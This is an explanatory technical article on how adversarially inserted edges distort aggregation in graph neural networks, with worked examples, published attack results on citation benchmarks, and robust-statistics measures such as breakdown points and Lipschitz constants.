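# How adversarially inserted edges distort message passing in graph neural networks

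## Message passing and the attacker who adds edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for network data, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange payments, or atoms and the bonds between them. It computes a vector for each item by repeatedly combining the vectors of the items linked to it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls it the default class of model for relational data, with uses including product recommendation, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Because the output for one item depends on its links, an attacker who adds a few false links may change that output without altering the item's own data.

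### Graphs, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a citation network, every node is a paper and every edge is a citation. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. For a paper, these usually record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the abstract.

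Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row v and column u if an edge joins nodes v and u, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of features per node. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats citations between papers as undirected edges, so A is symmetric.

Each paper also has a label naming its class, which here is its research topic. Node classification means predicting the labels of most nodes from the known labels of a few. On Cora, a citation network with seven topics, Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the total. The setup is transductive, meaning that the model has the features and links of every paper during training, including the papers whose topics it must predict.

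The links help because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of connected nodes to share a class is called homophily. When it holds, averaging over a paper's neighbours emphasises their shared topic and reduces the effect of unusual wording in any one abstract. The same averaging can blur the distinction the classifier needs if connected nodes usually belong to different classes (heterophily).

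### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The combining step is generally called *message passing*. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives a form of it that covers at least eight earlier models. In this form, each neighbour of a node contributes a message computed from the two nodes' current vectors and any features of the edge between them. The layer sums these messages, and an update function computes the node's new vector from the sum and its old vector. A node's vector at a given layer is its embedding, and the function that combines the neighbours' vectors is the aggregator.

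Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the simplest widely used case and the one that most attacks take as their starting point. One layer is

H⁽ˡ⁾ = σ( Â H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ ), with Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ contains the embeddings from the previous layer, one row per node, and H⁽⁰⁾ is the feature matrix X. The weight matrix W⁽ˡ⁾, learned in training, transforms every row in the same way. Multiplying by Â then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Finally, σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

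The identity matrix I in Â gives each node a self-loop, an edge to itself. Without it, a node's new embedding would contain nothing of its own old one. D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, with the self-loop counted, so a paper with three neighbours has d = 4. Multiplying by D^(−1/2) on both sides gives the link between v and u the weight 1/√(d_v d_u). Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, write the aggregation for a single node, which is the more useful form for studying attacks:

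a_v = Σ_u h_u / √(d_v d_u), where u runs over v and its neighbours.

Here h_u is the old embedding of node u, and a_v is the result before the layer applies W and σ.

For example, a paper might have three neighbours, two with three neighbours each and a famous one with 63. The paper's own vector and those of the two ordinary neighbours each get the weight 1/√(4 × 4) = 1/4, while the famous paper's vector gets 1/√(4 × 64) = 1/16. The weights depend only on the degrees, so a GCN gives less weight to a neighbour with many links whatever the vectors contain. The four weights here add up to about 0.81. Since the weights need not add up to 1, the operation is strictly a weighted sum, although much of the literature calls it a weighted mean.

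The normalisation also stops message passing from inflating values as layers are stacked. Kipf and Welling first derived an operator that adds the self-loops, I, after normalising A. This operator can double some patterns in the data each time it is applied, which makes a deep network numerically unstable. Adding the self-loops before normalising prevents the doubling.

### Sums, means and maxima

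Other models keep the same outline but change the aggregator. A sum adds the incoming vectors, and a mean divides that sum by the number of vectors. A maximum takes the largest value in each coordinate, so its output may combine coordinates from several neighbours. Suppose that in one coordinate the paper above has the value 1, its ordinary neighbours both have 2, and the famous paper has 7. The sum is 12, the mean is 3, the maximum is 7, and the GCN-weighted sum is about 1.7.

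These functions are the most common because a node's neighbours have no natural order, so the aggregator must return the same result however they are listed. As Bahi points out, a sum reflects the number of neighbours, a mean discards that number, and a maximum keeps only the largest value. The weight matrix W can be applied before or after a sum, a mean or a GCN-weighted sum with the same result. The order matters for a maximum, because the largest values before the transformation may belong to different neighbours from the largest values after it.

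### Why two layers reach two hops

The standard GCN has two layers. The second ends in a softmax, a function that turns each node's final numbers into class probabilities. After the first layer, each paper's embedding combines its own features with those of its neighbours. The second layer combines each paper's embedding with its neighbours' embeddings, so the result also includes features from two hops away. A network of L layers reaches L hops in the same way.

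Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, show which nodes a prediction depends on by leaving out the nonlinear function between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix W, and the class scores become Â²XW. The entry of Â² for nodes v and u is zero unless a path of at most two edges connects them, so most entries are zero in a large graph. If every node had four neighbours and no two neighbourhoods overlapped, a prediction would depend on 16 other nodes, 12 of them beyond the immediate neighbours. An attacker can therefore affect a paper's predicted topic through edges that do not touch the paper.

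### What the attacker may do

In a structure attack, the attacker adds or removes edges between existing nodes and leaves every node's features as they are. (Attacks on features exist too, and Zügner and colleagues study both kinds.) A budget limits the changes. If A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack and Δ is the budget, the condition is

Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ,

which counts each changed edge once. Some experiments instead set the budget as a share of the target's degree or of all the edges in the graph. Edges are all-or-nothing, so the attacker cannot spread a tiny change over the whole input, as attacks on image classifiers do with pixels.

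A change can be noticeable even when the attack budget is small, so Zügner and colleagues also use a statistical test to compare the degree distribution before and after the attack. They accept only changes that pass, and they set the threshold so strictly that two samples from the same distribution would fail 95% of the time.

Where the attacker changes edges matters as much as how many edges change. Chen and colleagues call an attack direct if it changes edges at the target node, the one whose prediction the attacker wants to alter, and indirect if it changes edges elsewhere in the target's surroundings. Zügner and colleagues instead classify attacks by which nodes the attacker controls, and call an attack an "influencer attack" if the target is not one of them. As written, that condition would still let the attacker connect a controlled node to the target, which Chen and colleagues would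 count as a direct attack.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) defines evasion as an attack after the model is trained and poisoning as an attack before. Under evasion, the model keeps the weights it learned on the clean graph, so any change in the output comes from the changed edges alone. This makes evasion the cleaner setting for studying an aggregator. Under poisoning, the model trains on the altered graph, so the new edges can distort the weights as well. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to predict how each change will affect training, but Zügner and colleagues consider it the more realistic threat in transductive classification, where the model trains on a graph that already includes the nodes under attack.

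The attacker also needs a model for computing which edges do damage. In a transfer attack, this model differs from the one the attacker means to fool. Zügner and colleagues choose edges with the simplified formula Â²XW and then test them on full networks. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) compute attacks on an ordinary GCN and give the same altered graph to every defended model they compare. The comparison is fair in that all the models face identical edges, and a defence gains nothing by obscuring its gradients, the derivatives that attackers use to rank possible changes. But only an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes on the defended model itself, targets the weak points of a particular defence. Good results against transfer attacks alone are therefore weaker evidence of robustness.

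### Accounts that link to reputable ones

Fraud detection is the most natural example. Members of a fraud ring tend to be densely connected to one another, and a graph neural network can detect that pattern. Bahi describes how fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover. When the model averages over a fraudulent account's neighbours, the vectors of honest customers dilute the evidence of fraud. The added edges are direct insertions, and in many systems an account holder can make them alone, for instance by sending small payments to well-known shops or following respected users.

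Zügner and colleagues describe an indirect attack, in which a fraudster hijacks several accounts and manipulates them so that the model misclassifies another account the fraudster doesn't control. They also mention fake friendships in social networks. How closely such cases resemble the published attacks depends on the system. Many of those attacks assume that the attacker can connect any two nodes, and Bahi cautions that a real adversary may not be able to.

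### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments on these attacks use small citation networks, especially Cora, Cora ML and Citeseer. Cora and Cora ML are separate datasets despite their similar names. Many papers use only a graph's largest connected component, the largest part in which a path joins every pair of nodes, so node and edge counts for the same dataset can differ between papers.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Source of the counts |
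|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, whole graph | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | Kipf and Welling |
| Cora, largest component | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Cora ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Citeseer, whole graph | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | Kipf and Welling |
| Citeseer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | Geisler and colleagues |

The average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, since every edge adds one to the degree of two nodes. (Geisler and colleagues list 7,336 edges for Citeseer because they count each edge in both directions.)

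These degrees are low. A typical paper in Cora has about four neighbours, so with the self-loop its aggregator receives five vectors. One inserted edge supplies a sixth of the new input, and three supply more than a third. Many papers have fewer neighbours and are more exposed. Bahi reports that researchers now consider the citation networks too small to tell good models apart. The low degrees are a further problem for research on attacks, because a node in a payment or social network may have many more genuine neighbours. A budget of one or two edges that overwhelms a paper in Cora could have little effect there.

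### An inserted edge as an extra data point

Geisler and colleagues start from the observation that an inserted edge adds a data point to the aggregator's input (removing an edge takes one away). In the first layer, the Cora paper still receives the same five vectors, unchanged, along with a sixth. In a GCN, the paper's degree also rises by one, which slightly lowers the weights of the existing neighbours. Because the edge is undirected, the node at its other end receives an extra vector too.

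The attacker cannot change node features, and so cannot write the sixth vector, but can choose which node supplies it. For a Cora paper with four neighbours, there are 2,703 candidate nodes. A useful choice is likely to be a node whose vector is far from those of the genuine neighbours.

The aggregator can be seen as an estimator that summarises a small sample, and the attacker as someone who adds bad observations to it. Statisticians have studied that problem since the 1960s. One of their measures is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues hypothesised that the aggregator's sensitivity to outliers contributes to the fragility of the whole network.

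## What one inserted edge does to a sum, a mean and a maximum

Simple algebra gives the exact shift that one extra vector causes. Let n be the number of vectors that node v aggregates before the attack, its own included, and let m be their mean, so that their sum is nm. An inserted edge adds a vector x, with these results:

- Sum: nm becomes nm + x, a shift of x.
- Mean: m becomes (nm + x)/(n + 1), a shift of (x − m)/(n + 1).

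Both shifts are linear in x. A node twice as far from m in the same direction moves the mean twice as far. Neither shift is bounded, so a sufficiently extreme x could move the output any distance.

An inserted edge changes the sum more when the new neighbour's feature vector x is further from zero. The change in the mean depends instead on how far x is from m, the average of the existing neighbours. A new neighbour with x equal to m therefore leaves the mean unchanged but adds m to the sum, while an all-zero vector leaves the sum unchanged and shrinks the mean towards zero.

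Dividing by n + 1 makes the mean easiest to move at nodes with few neighbours. A Cora paper with four neighbours has n = 5, so one inserted edge moves its mean a sixth of the way to x. At a node with 99 neighbours, the same edge moves the mean about 1% of the way. The edge adds x to the sum at every node, but the genuine total nm grows with the number of neighbours, so x is smaller relative to that total at a well-connected node.

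If the attacker adds k vectors whose average is x̄, the mean shifts by k(x̄ − m)/(n + k). Vectors on opposite sides of m cancel, so the attacker does better by choosing new neighbours that resemble one another. Geisler and colleagues plotted this for one attacked node in a two-dimensional projection. The inserted neighbours formed a tight cluster, and once they made up about 25% of the inputs, the output left the convex hull of the genuine vectors, which is the set of all their possible weighted averages.

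### Two triangles and one edge

A graph with six nodes is enough to show a change of class. Nodes v, a and b form a triangle, and each has a single feature with value 1. Nodes u, w1 and w2 form another triangle, and each has a single feature with value −4. The model has one layer with self-loops and classifies each node by the sign of its aggregated value.

Before the attack, v aggregates 1, 1 and 1, for a sum of 3 and a mean of 1. The attacker adds the edge v–u. Now v aggregates 1, 1, 1 and −4, so its sum is −1 and its mean is −0.25. One edge has changed the predicted class of v under both aggregators, although three of its four inputs still have the value 1. (The median of the four inputs is still 1.)

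The sum and the mean change sign together because one is a positive multiple of the other. To flip the sign, the new value x must outweigh the total of the genuine ones, so here it must be below −3. If the second triangle had the feature −2, the sum would fall only to 1 and v would keep its class.

The attacker needs more edges when v has more neighbours. If v had ten neighbours with the feature 1, the attacker would need three edges to nodes with the feature −4, since 11 − 12 = −1. With 100 such neighbours, the attacker would need 26.

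Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, found this dependence on degree when they attacked a GCN that uses a plain mean. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 78% to less than 4% on nodes with at most five neighbours and from 100% to 50% on nodes with 11 to 20. It stayed at 100% on nodes with more than 20. These figures come from one run that they present as typical. Their attacker creates new nodes and writes their features, so it has more freedom than one who only inserts edges between existing nodes.

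### How extreme the new vector can be

Since x has to be the vector of an existing node, Geisler and colleagues treat unlimited outliers as a worst case for analysis rather than a description of real attacks. If every feature is 0 or 1, as when features record which words a paper contains, the first-layer mean can move by at most 1/(n + 1) in each coordinate, or a sixth for the Cora paper with four neighbours. But Cora has 1,433 features, and the weight matrix W combines them, so many small shifts may add up to a large change in a class score. Chen and colleagues note that although no node has an infinite value, a node with a rather different value is enough in practice.

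The limit on x seems to matter in some graphs. Wang and colleagues attacked single nodes in a Reddit graph with 232,965 nodes and continuous features, using GraphSAGE, a network that aggregates a random sample of each node's neighbours. When the attacker changed edges between existing nodes, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. When the attacker added fake nodes, it fell to 7%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the continuous features. The two attacks differ in more than the choice of x, so the gap doesn't isolate its effect. The average node in this graph also has about 100 neighbours, so adding an ordinary vector from elsewhere in the graph has little effect.

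Deleting an edge gives the attacker much less choice than inserting one. If the attacker removes a neighbour with vector y, the mean shifts by (m − y)/(n − 1). But y must be one of the vectors already present, so the shift is large only if a genuine neighbour was unusual. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that removing some of a node's finite inputs cannot send their mean to infinity, whereas adding one extreme input can.

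The asymmetry also appears outside security. *RADE* (Saber and Salehi-Abari, 2026) randomly adds and drops edges during training to reduce overfitting, and finds that the two operations are generally not interchangeable. It subtracts from each added message a weighted average over all the node's non-neighbours, so that random additions contribute nothing on average. This correction would not neutralise an attack, because the attacker picks x for its distance from the average.

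### What the degree weights of a GCN change

Many aggregators are weighted sums that differ only in their weights. Saber and Salehi-Abari write the plain sum, the GCN and graph attention in this common form. If α_j is the weight of an existing input h_j, α′_j its weight after the insertion and α_x the weight of the new vector, the shift at v is

α_x x + Σ_j (α′_j − α_j) h_j.

The first term is the new neighbour's contribution, and the second comes from reweighting the old inputs. For a plain sum, α_x is 1 and the second term is zero. For a mean, α_x is 1/(n + 1) and the second term is −m/(n + 1), which gives the formula above.

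In a GCN, both terms depend on degrees. Let d_v and d_u be the numbers of neighbours of v and u before the insertion, without self-loops. The new edge raises each number by one and the self-loop adds one more, so the new neighbour enters with the weight

α_x = 1/√((d_v + 2)(d_u + 2)).

The new edge also shrinks the weight of every existing neighbour of v by the factor √((d_v + 1)/(d_v + 2)). The weight of v's own vector shrinks by the factor (d_v + 1)/(d_v + 2), without the square root, because the degree of v enters that weight twice.

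The weight α_x falls as d_u rises, so an inserted neighbour with few links distorts the result more than an equally unusual one with many. The paper from the previous section has two ordinary neighbours and a famous one. Inserting an edge lowers the weight of each ordinary neighbour from 0.25 to about 0.22, and the paper's own weight from 0.25 to 0.20. The new neighbour's weight is about 0.26 if it had only one link before the insertion, which is more than any genuine input, and about 0.06 if it had 63.

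Some kinds of camouflage are less effective against a GCN than against a mean, because a GCN gives less weight to neighbors with many links. Suppose a fraudulent account with three links sends a payment to a shop that has 9,998 customers. A mean gives the shop's vector a fifth of the total weight, while a GCN gives it a weight of about 0.004. Against a GCN, the account would do better to connect to honest customers with few links.

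In *Structack* (2021), Hussain, Helic and colleagues tested the role of degree without choosing nodes by their features. They sorted the nodes of each of five graphs into ten groups by degree, added 5% more edges between random members of two groups, and trained a GCN on the result. Edges between low-degree nodes reduced accuracy most. This result fits the formula but does not isolate α_x, because both ends of such an edge are also easily moved.

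Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, turned the formula into an attack. They score each possible new neighbour by multiplying its weight α_x by its dissimilarity to the target, which they compute from an ordinary GCN's predictions. Their simplest attack connects the target to the highest-scoring nodes without testing any edge's effect on the model. When it added as many edges as the target had neighbours, it succeeded against a GCN on 75% of targets in Cora, 62% in Citeseer and 91% in Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 papers. A first-layer calculation like this can therefore find many damaging edges, but their stronger attacks, which test candidate edges on a GCN, succeeded on 94% to 97% of targets in Cora.

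The new neighbours in those stronger attacks had an average degree between 1.15 and 1.94, compared with graph averages between 3.5 and 4.5. This is partly because Fang and colleagues shortlist candidates with a score that favours low degrees. *GUARD* (2022) provides more independent evidence from three attacks that rank edges by gradients. A majority of the nodes these attacks selected most often had a degree of 2 or less.

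High-degree nodes are useful to an attacker for a different reason, because a change at a hub reaches more of the graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) makes this point about models that classify whole graphs. Even so, in its example of fake news on Twitter, the malicious nodes almost never connected to the original tweet at the centre, but to peripheral nodes instead.

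### The other end of the edge

In the six-node example, u also receives v's vector, which moves u's mean from −4 to −2.75 but doesn't change its class. With a mean, the inserted edge can affect its two ends very differently, because the new vector has weight 1/(d_v + 2) at v and 1/(d_u + 2) at u. A GCN uses the same weight at both ends.

In a GCN, an inserted edge at v also slightly changes the aggregation at v's other neighbours within the same layer. The weight of v in the aggregation at a neighbour a depends on the degree of v, so when the new edge raises that degree, v counts for less at a. Wang and colleagues describe this using the normalised adjacency matrix, where an inserted edge alters two rows if the model uses a mean, and two rows and two columns if it uses the GCN's normalisation.

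The table gives the first-layer values in the example. In the clean graph every weight is 1/3, so the mean and the GCN agree.

| Node | Clean graph, mean and GCN | After the insertion, mean | After the insertion, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| u | −4 | −2.75 | −3.06 |
| w1 and w2 | −4 | −4 | −3.82 |

The GCN value at v is the sum of 1/4 from its own vector, 2/√12 from a and b together, and −4/4 from u. This comes to about −0.17, so the inserted edge flips v under the GCN as well. If u had 63 neighbours instead of two, its weight at v would be 0.06, and v would keep its class with a value of about 0.58. Under a mean, the number of neighbours u has would not affect v.

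Wang and colleagues infer that the GCN's normalisation is more vulnerable than the mean when the attacker adds few edges, because more of the matrix changes, and less vulnerable when the attacker adds many, because each entry changes less. Their evidence for the claim about few edges is thin. When they attacked single nodes in Cora with their own method, accuracy fell to 9% with the mean and 8% with the GCN's normalisation. With an older gradient-based attack, the mean was more vulnerable, and accuracy fell to 10% with it and 56% with the GCN's normalisation.

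### The maximum

Let M_i be the largest genuine value in coordinate i and x_i the inserted vector's value there. The maximum rises by x_i − M_i if that difference is positive and otherwise stays the same. Having more neighbours does not dilute this change as it would in a mean, so extra genuine neighbours help only if one of them raises M_i.

An outlier can therefore raise a coordinate of the maximum without limit but can never lower it. In the example, the attacker inserted the edge to change v's class, but the maximum at v stays at 1 because −4 is below it. At the other end of the edge, u now aggregates −4, −4, −4 and 1, so its maximum rises from −4 to 1 and u changes class.

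This one-sidedness gives v little protection in a trained network, which usually transforms the vectors before taking the maximum. If the transformation multiplies every feature by −1, the inputs at v become −1, −1, −1 and 4, and the maximum rises from −1 to 4. A network with many coordinates is likely to have some that rise with evidence for the wrong class, and the attacker can push those up. The coordinates that support the right class stay at least as high as before, so the attacker cannot remove that evidence and has to outweigh it.

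Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Framework for Graph Neural Network*, judged the maximum very sensitive to a new neighbour that has a large value and comes from another class, so they chose the mean for their defence. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, bound how far the mean and the maximum can move when one vector joins a set of n. The mean moves by at most the average distance from the new vector to the old ones, divided by n + 1. Their bound for the maximum, which doesn't shrink as n grows, is the distance from the new vector to the nearest old one, multiplied by √d for vectors with d coordinates.

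They also measured the effect on networks that classify three-dimensional objects, each represented as a set of points. They added the single point farthest from the origin in the whole collection to every test object. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with a maximum and by 2.0 with a mean. In a second test, on film reviews, they added a little random noise to every vector in a set, and the order reversed. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points with a maximum and by 13.6 with a mean. Inserting an edge resembles the first test because it leaves the other inputs unchanged and adds one that may lie far away. But the small loss for the mean would not carry over to a citation network, where the inserted input may be one of only six being averaged.

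### Attention

A graph attention network, or GAT, computes a weighted mean with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A learned function gives each neighbour a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the weighted mean at v was a before the insertion, the new neighbour takes a share α_x and every old weight shrinks by the factor 1 − α_x. The shift is therefore

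α_x (x − a),

where x and a are vectors after the layer's learned transformation. An ordinary mean has the same formula with α_x fixed at 1/(n + 1). Under attention, α_x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and x helps to determine it. A network that gives the outlier a low score almost ignores it, while a high score draws the output nearly all the way to x.

In the example, suppose the three genuine inputs at v each have score 0 and the outlier has score s. The outlier's weight is then α_x = eˢ/(3 + eˢ). At s = −2 this weight is about 4%, and the output at v is 0.78. At s = 2 it is about 71%, and the output falls to −2.56. The class changes once α_x exceeds 20%, so v keeps its class only if the network scores the outlier at least 0.29 below the genuine neighbours.

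A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given distance between two inputs. Nikolentzos and Skianis establish one for the sum, the mean and the maximum, each under a suitable distance between sets, but prove that some attention functions have none under any of the three distances they study. With attention, the change in the weights can add to the change in the vectors.

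The original GAT is also vulnerable because every node ranks its possible neighbours in the same order. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) rewrites the score for neighbour j at node i as LeakyReLU(p_i + q_j), where p_i depends only on node i and q_j only on the neighbour. Since LeakyReLU is an increasing function, the ranking depends only on q_j. (A GAT usually runs several attention functions in parallel, each with its own ranking.) An attacker could therefore find a node with a very high q_j and connect it to any target, where it would receive more weight than any lower-ranked neighbour. The attack would still need that node's vector to point towards the wrong class.

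Brody and colleagues correct this with GATv2, which applies the nonlinear function before the last learned weights, so that the ranking of neighbours can differ between nodes. When they added random edges to two large graphs before training, GATv2 lost less accuracy than GAT, and they suggest that it learns to give false edges less weight. Random edges are a much weaker test than chosen ones, because an attacker can look for a neighbour that the network scores highly.

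Fang and colleagues' most successful attack worked on 97% of targets in Cora against a GCN but on only 66% against a GAT. They had computed the edges on a GCN and favoured low-degree neighbours, which get extra weight from a GCN's normalisation but not from attention. The lower figure may therefore reflect an attack poorly suited to a GAT as much as any resistance to outliers.

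## The breakdown point of an aggregator, and what it does not show

The formulas so far give the shift for particular vectors. To compare aggregators in general, Geisler et al. and Chen et al. use measures from robust statistics, the study of estimates from data that contain outliers. *Robust Statistics Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) introduces the subject with the annual incomes of ten people, given as natural logarithms. Nine values lie between 9.52 and 10.47, or roughly $14,000 to $35,000. The tenth is 15.21, about $4 million. Adding the tenth person raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49, above all nine ordinary values, but raises the median only from 9.96 to 9.98.

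### Influence function, maximum bias and breakdown point

Suppose a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a genuine distribution F and the remaining share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution H. An estimator T, such as the mean, turns this mixture into a number. Three measures describe how far that number can be from T(F), the estimate from genuine data alone.

The influence function covers the case of very few bad data, all at one point x:

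IF(x) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)] / ε,

where δ_x is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, whose value on genuine data is m, the influence function is x − m, which has no limit. The same expression appears when one inserted edge shifts the mean of n inputs by (x − m)/(n + 1), since dividing this shift by the new vector's share, 1/(n + 1), leaves x − m. For the median, the influence function has the same size wherever x lies, and only its sign depends on x. That size is about 1.25 if F is the standard normal distribution.

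The maximum bias applies to any share ε and allows the bad data to lie anywhere:

B(ε) = sup_H |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)|.

Here "sup" means the largest value over all choices of H, or infinity if there is no limit. The maximum bias of the mean is infinite for every ε above zero. The median's bias is largest when all the bad data lie far out on one side. Everything below the new median b is then genuine, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of F below b. If F is standard normal, b is 0.14 when 10% of the data are bad, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

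*When does the Tukey median work?* (2020), which studies a version of the median for many dimensions, defines the breakdown point as the smallest fraction ε of corrupted inputs at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. The mean's breakdown point is 0 and the median's is 50%.

Rousseeuw shows all three measures in one graph of maximum bias against ε. The slope of the curve at zero is the largest absolute value of the influence function, and the curve goes to infinity at the breakdown point. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) reproduces a standard textbook's rule of thumb that the initial slope predicts the bias quite accurately up to a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable up to half of it. For the median, half the breakdown point is 25%, where the slope predicts a bias of 0.31 and the true bias is 0.43.

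Rousseeuw compares a trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the data, with Huber's estimator, which limits the pull of distant points without discarding them. With suitable settings the two have the same influence function, but the trimmed mean breaks down at 25% and Huber's estimator at 50%. The breakdown point does not measure how far an estimate moves before it breaks down, and the course notes call it "a very rough notion".

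### Replacing inputs and adding them

A node aggregates a handful of vectors, so the definition has to work for small samples. Geisler and colleagues let the attacker replace m of the n vectors in a set X, which gives a new set X̃. The breakdown point of an estimator t is then

ε*(t, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖t(X) − t(X̃)‖ = ∞ }.

Chen and colleagues instead let the attacker add m vectors to the n genuine ones, so the bad share is m/(n + m). They also work with one coordinate at a time, which loses nothing for an aggregator that treats each coordinate separately. *Short course on robust statistics* uses replacement but reports the largest share that an estimator tolerates, so its values are one input lower. The same aggregator therefore has different breakdown points in different papers. These are the values for a Cora paper with four neighbours, whose aggregator receives five vectors:

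| Definition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of replaced inputs that breaks it | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Smallest share of added inputs that breaks it | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Largest share of replaced inputs that it tolerates | 0 | 2/5 |

The adding definition better fits an attacker who inserts edges, because replacing a neighbour uses two changes from the budget, one deletion and one insertion. Under the adding definition, five insertions break the median of the Cora paper. Two deletions and three insertions would also break it, which is again five changes. Geisler and colleagues prove their results for replacement, but they note that the proofs also apply to added points. In that case, their aggregator holds as long as there are fewer added points than genuine ones.

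### One added input breaks the mean

One added input can move the mean any distance. If the attacker adds a vector x to n genuine inputs with mean m, the mean shifts by ‖x − m‖/(n + 1). This shift exceeds any given distance R if x is more than (n + 1)R away from m. An attack needs at least one input, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), the lowest value that the adding definition allows.

A single input can also break a sum or a maximum, because increasing x can raise either without limit. The same is true of the weighted sum in a GCN, because the new neighbour's weight is always positive.

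The value 1/(n + 1) is a poor guide to which nodes are easy to attack. It is 1/6 for a node with four neighbours and 1/100 for one with 98, which implies that the mean is less robust at the well-connected node, even though the same inserted vector moves that node's mean much less. The breakdown point is the fraction of inputs needed to cause unlimited damage, and for the mean one input is enough at every node.

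### Why one half is the ceiling

An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding the same vector a to every input also adds a to the output. The mean, the median and the maximum all have this property. No such estimator can have a breakdown point above one half under the adding definition.

Let X be the n genuine inputs. The attacker adds a copy of each one, shifted by a, so the aggregator receives Y = X ∪ (X + a). Shifting all of Y back by a gives (X − a) ∪ X, which also consists of the genuine inputs and n added ones. By equivariance, the outputs for these two sets differ by exactly a, so at least one of them must be ‖a‖/2 or more away from the output for X alone. Since a can be arbitrarily large, n added inputs, half of the total, are always enough to move the output arbitrarily far.

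In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather (2007) prove the version for replaced inputs in the same way, by shifting about half of the sample. In a published comment on their earlier work, Rousseeuw notes that statisticians have known this limit since a 1982 paper by Donoho. The median reaches this limit and has the smallest maximum bias of any translation-equivariant estimator of a single number.

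*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives an example with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ. If λ is 100, the median is 51.55, far from both groups. Nothing in the data indicates which group is genuine. The paper's proof requires the second group to be an exact copy of the first, shifted by λ. If the fourth number is 1.51 + λ instead, some equivariant estimators can avoid breaking down, although the median still breaks down.

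Equivariance also rules out trivial answers. A function that returns zero for every input never breaks down, but it is useless as an aggregator.

### Lipschitz constants

An aggregator's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how far its output moves per unit of distance between inputs, depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of vectors. Nikolentzos and Skianis use three distances:

- The earth mover's distance gives every vector in a set an equal share of a total weight of 1. It is the least work needed to move the weight of one set onto the other, where work is weight times distance.
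- The matching distance pairs each vector of the smaller set with one from the larger, choosing the pairs that give the lowest total. It adds up the distances within the pairs and the lengths of any unpaired vectors.
- The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any vector in either set and the nearest vector in the other.

They prove that, for sets of varying size, each standard aggregator has a Lipschitz constant under only one of these distances. In the table, x is the inserted vector and d is the number of coordinates.

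| Aggregator | Distance | Constant | Distance between the sets before and after the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Earth mover's | 1 | At most the average distance from x to the n old vectors, divided by n + 1 |
| Sum | Matching | 1 | At most the length of x |
| Maximum | Hausdorff | √d | Distance from x to the nearest old vector |

When the sets have equal size, the maximum has a Lipschitz constant under all three distances. This result applies when an attacker swaps one neighbour for another, but not when the attacker only inserts one, because that changes the size of the set.

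The median has a better breakdown point than the mean but a worse Lipschitz constant. A mean can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still break at a single input, because a distant input makes the distance between the original and altered sets large, and the constant then permits an equally large shift in the mean. For the median, if three of five inputs are 0 and two are 1, moving one input from 0 to 1 changes the set by an earth mover's distance of only 1/5, but the median jumps from 0 to 1. With 51 zeros and 50 ones, the same jump takes a distance of only 1/101, so no single Lipschitz constant works for the median on sets of every size.

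### From a fragile aggregator to a fragile network

The explanation that Chen and colleagues give for the success of structure attacks has three steps:

1. An inserted edge adds an input to the aggregator.
2. One bad input is enough to break the aggregator.
3. The network is therefore fragile.

Step 1 is true by construction for a direct attack. In an indirect attack, the target aggregates the same number of vectors as before, and Chen and colleagues argue that the damage reaches it through its neighbours' distorted embeddings. Step 2 follows from the proof above if the bad input can be arbitrarily large.

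Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues write only that a network built on a non-robust aggregator "tends to be non-robust", though elsewhere they attribute the success of structure attacks to the weighted mean. Geisler and colleagues treat the aggregator as one weakness in addition to those neural networks already have.

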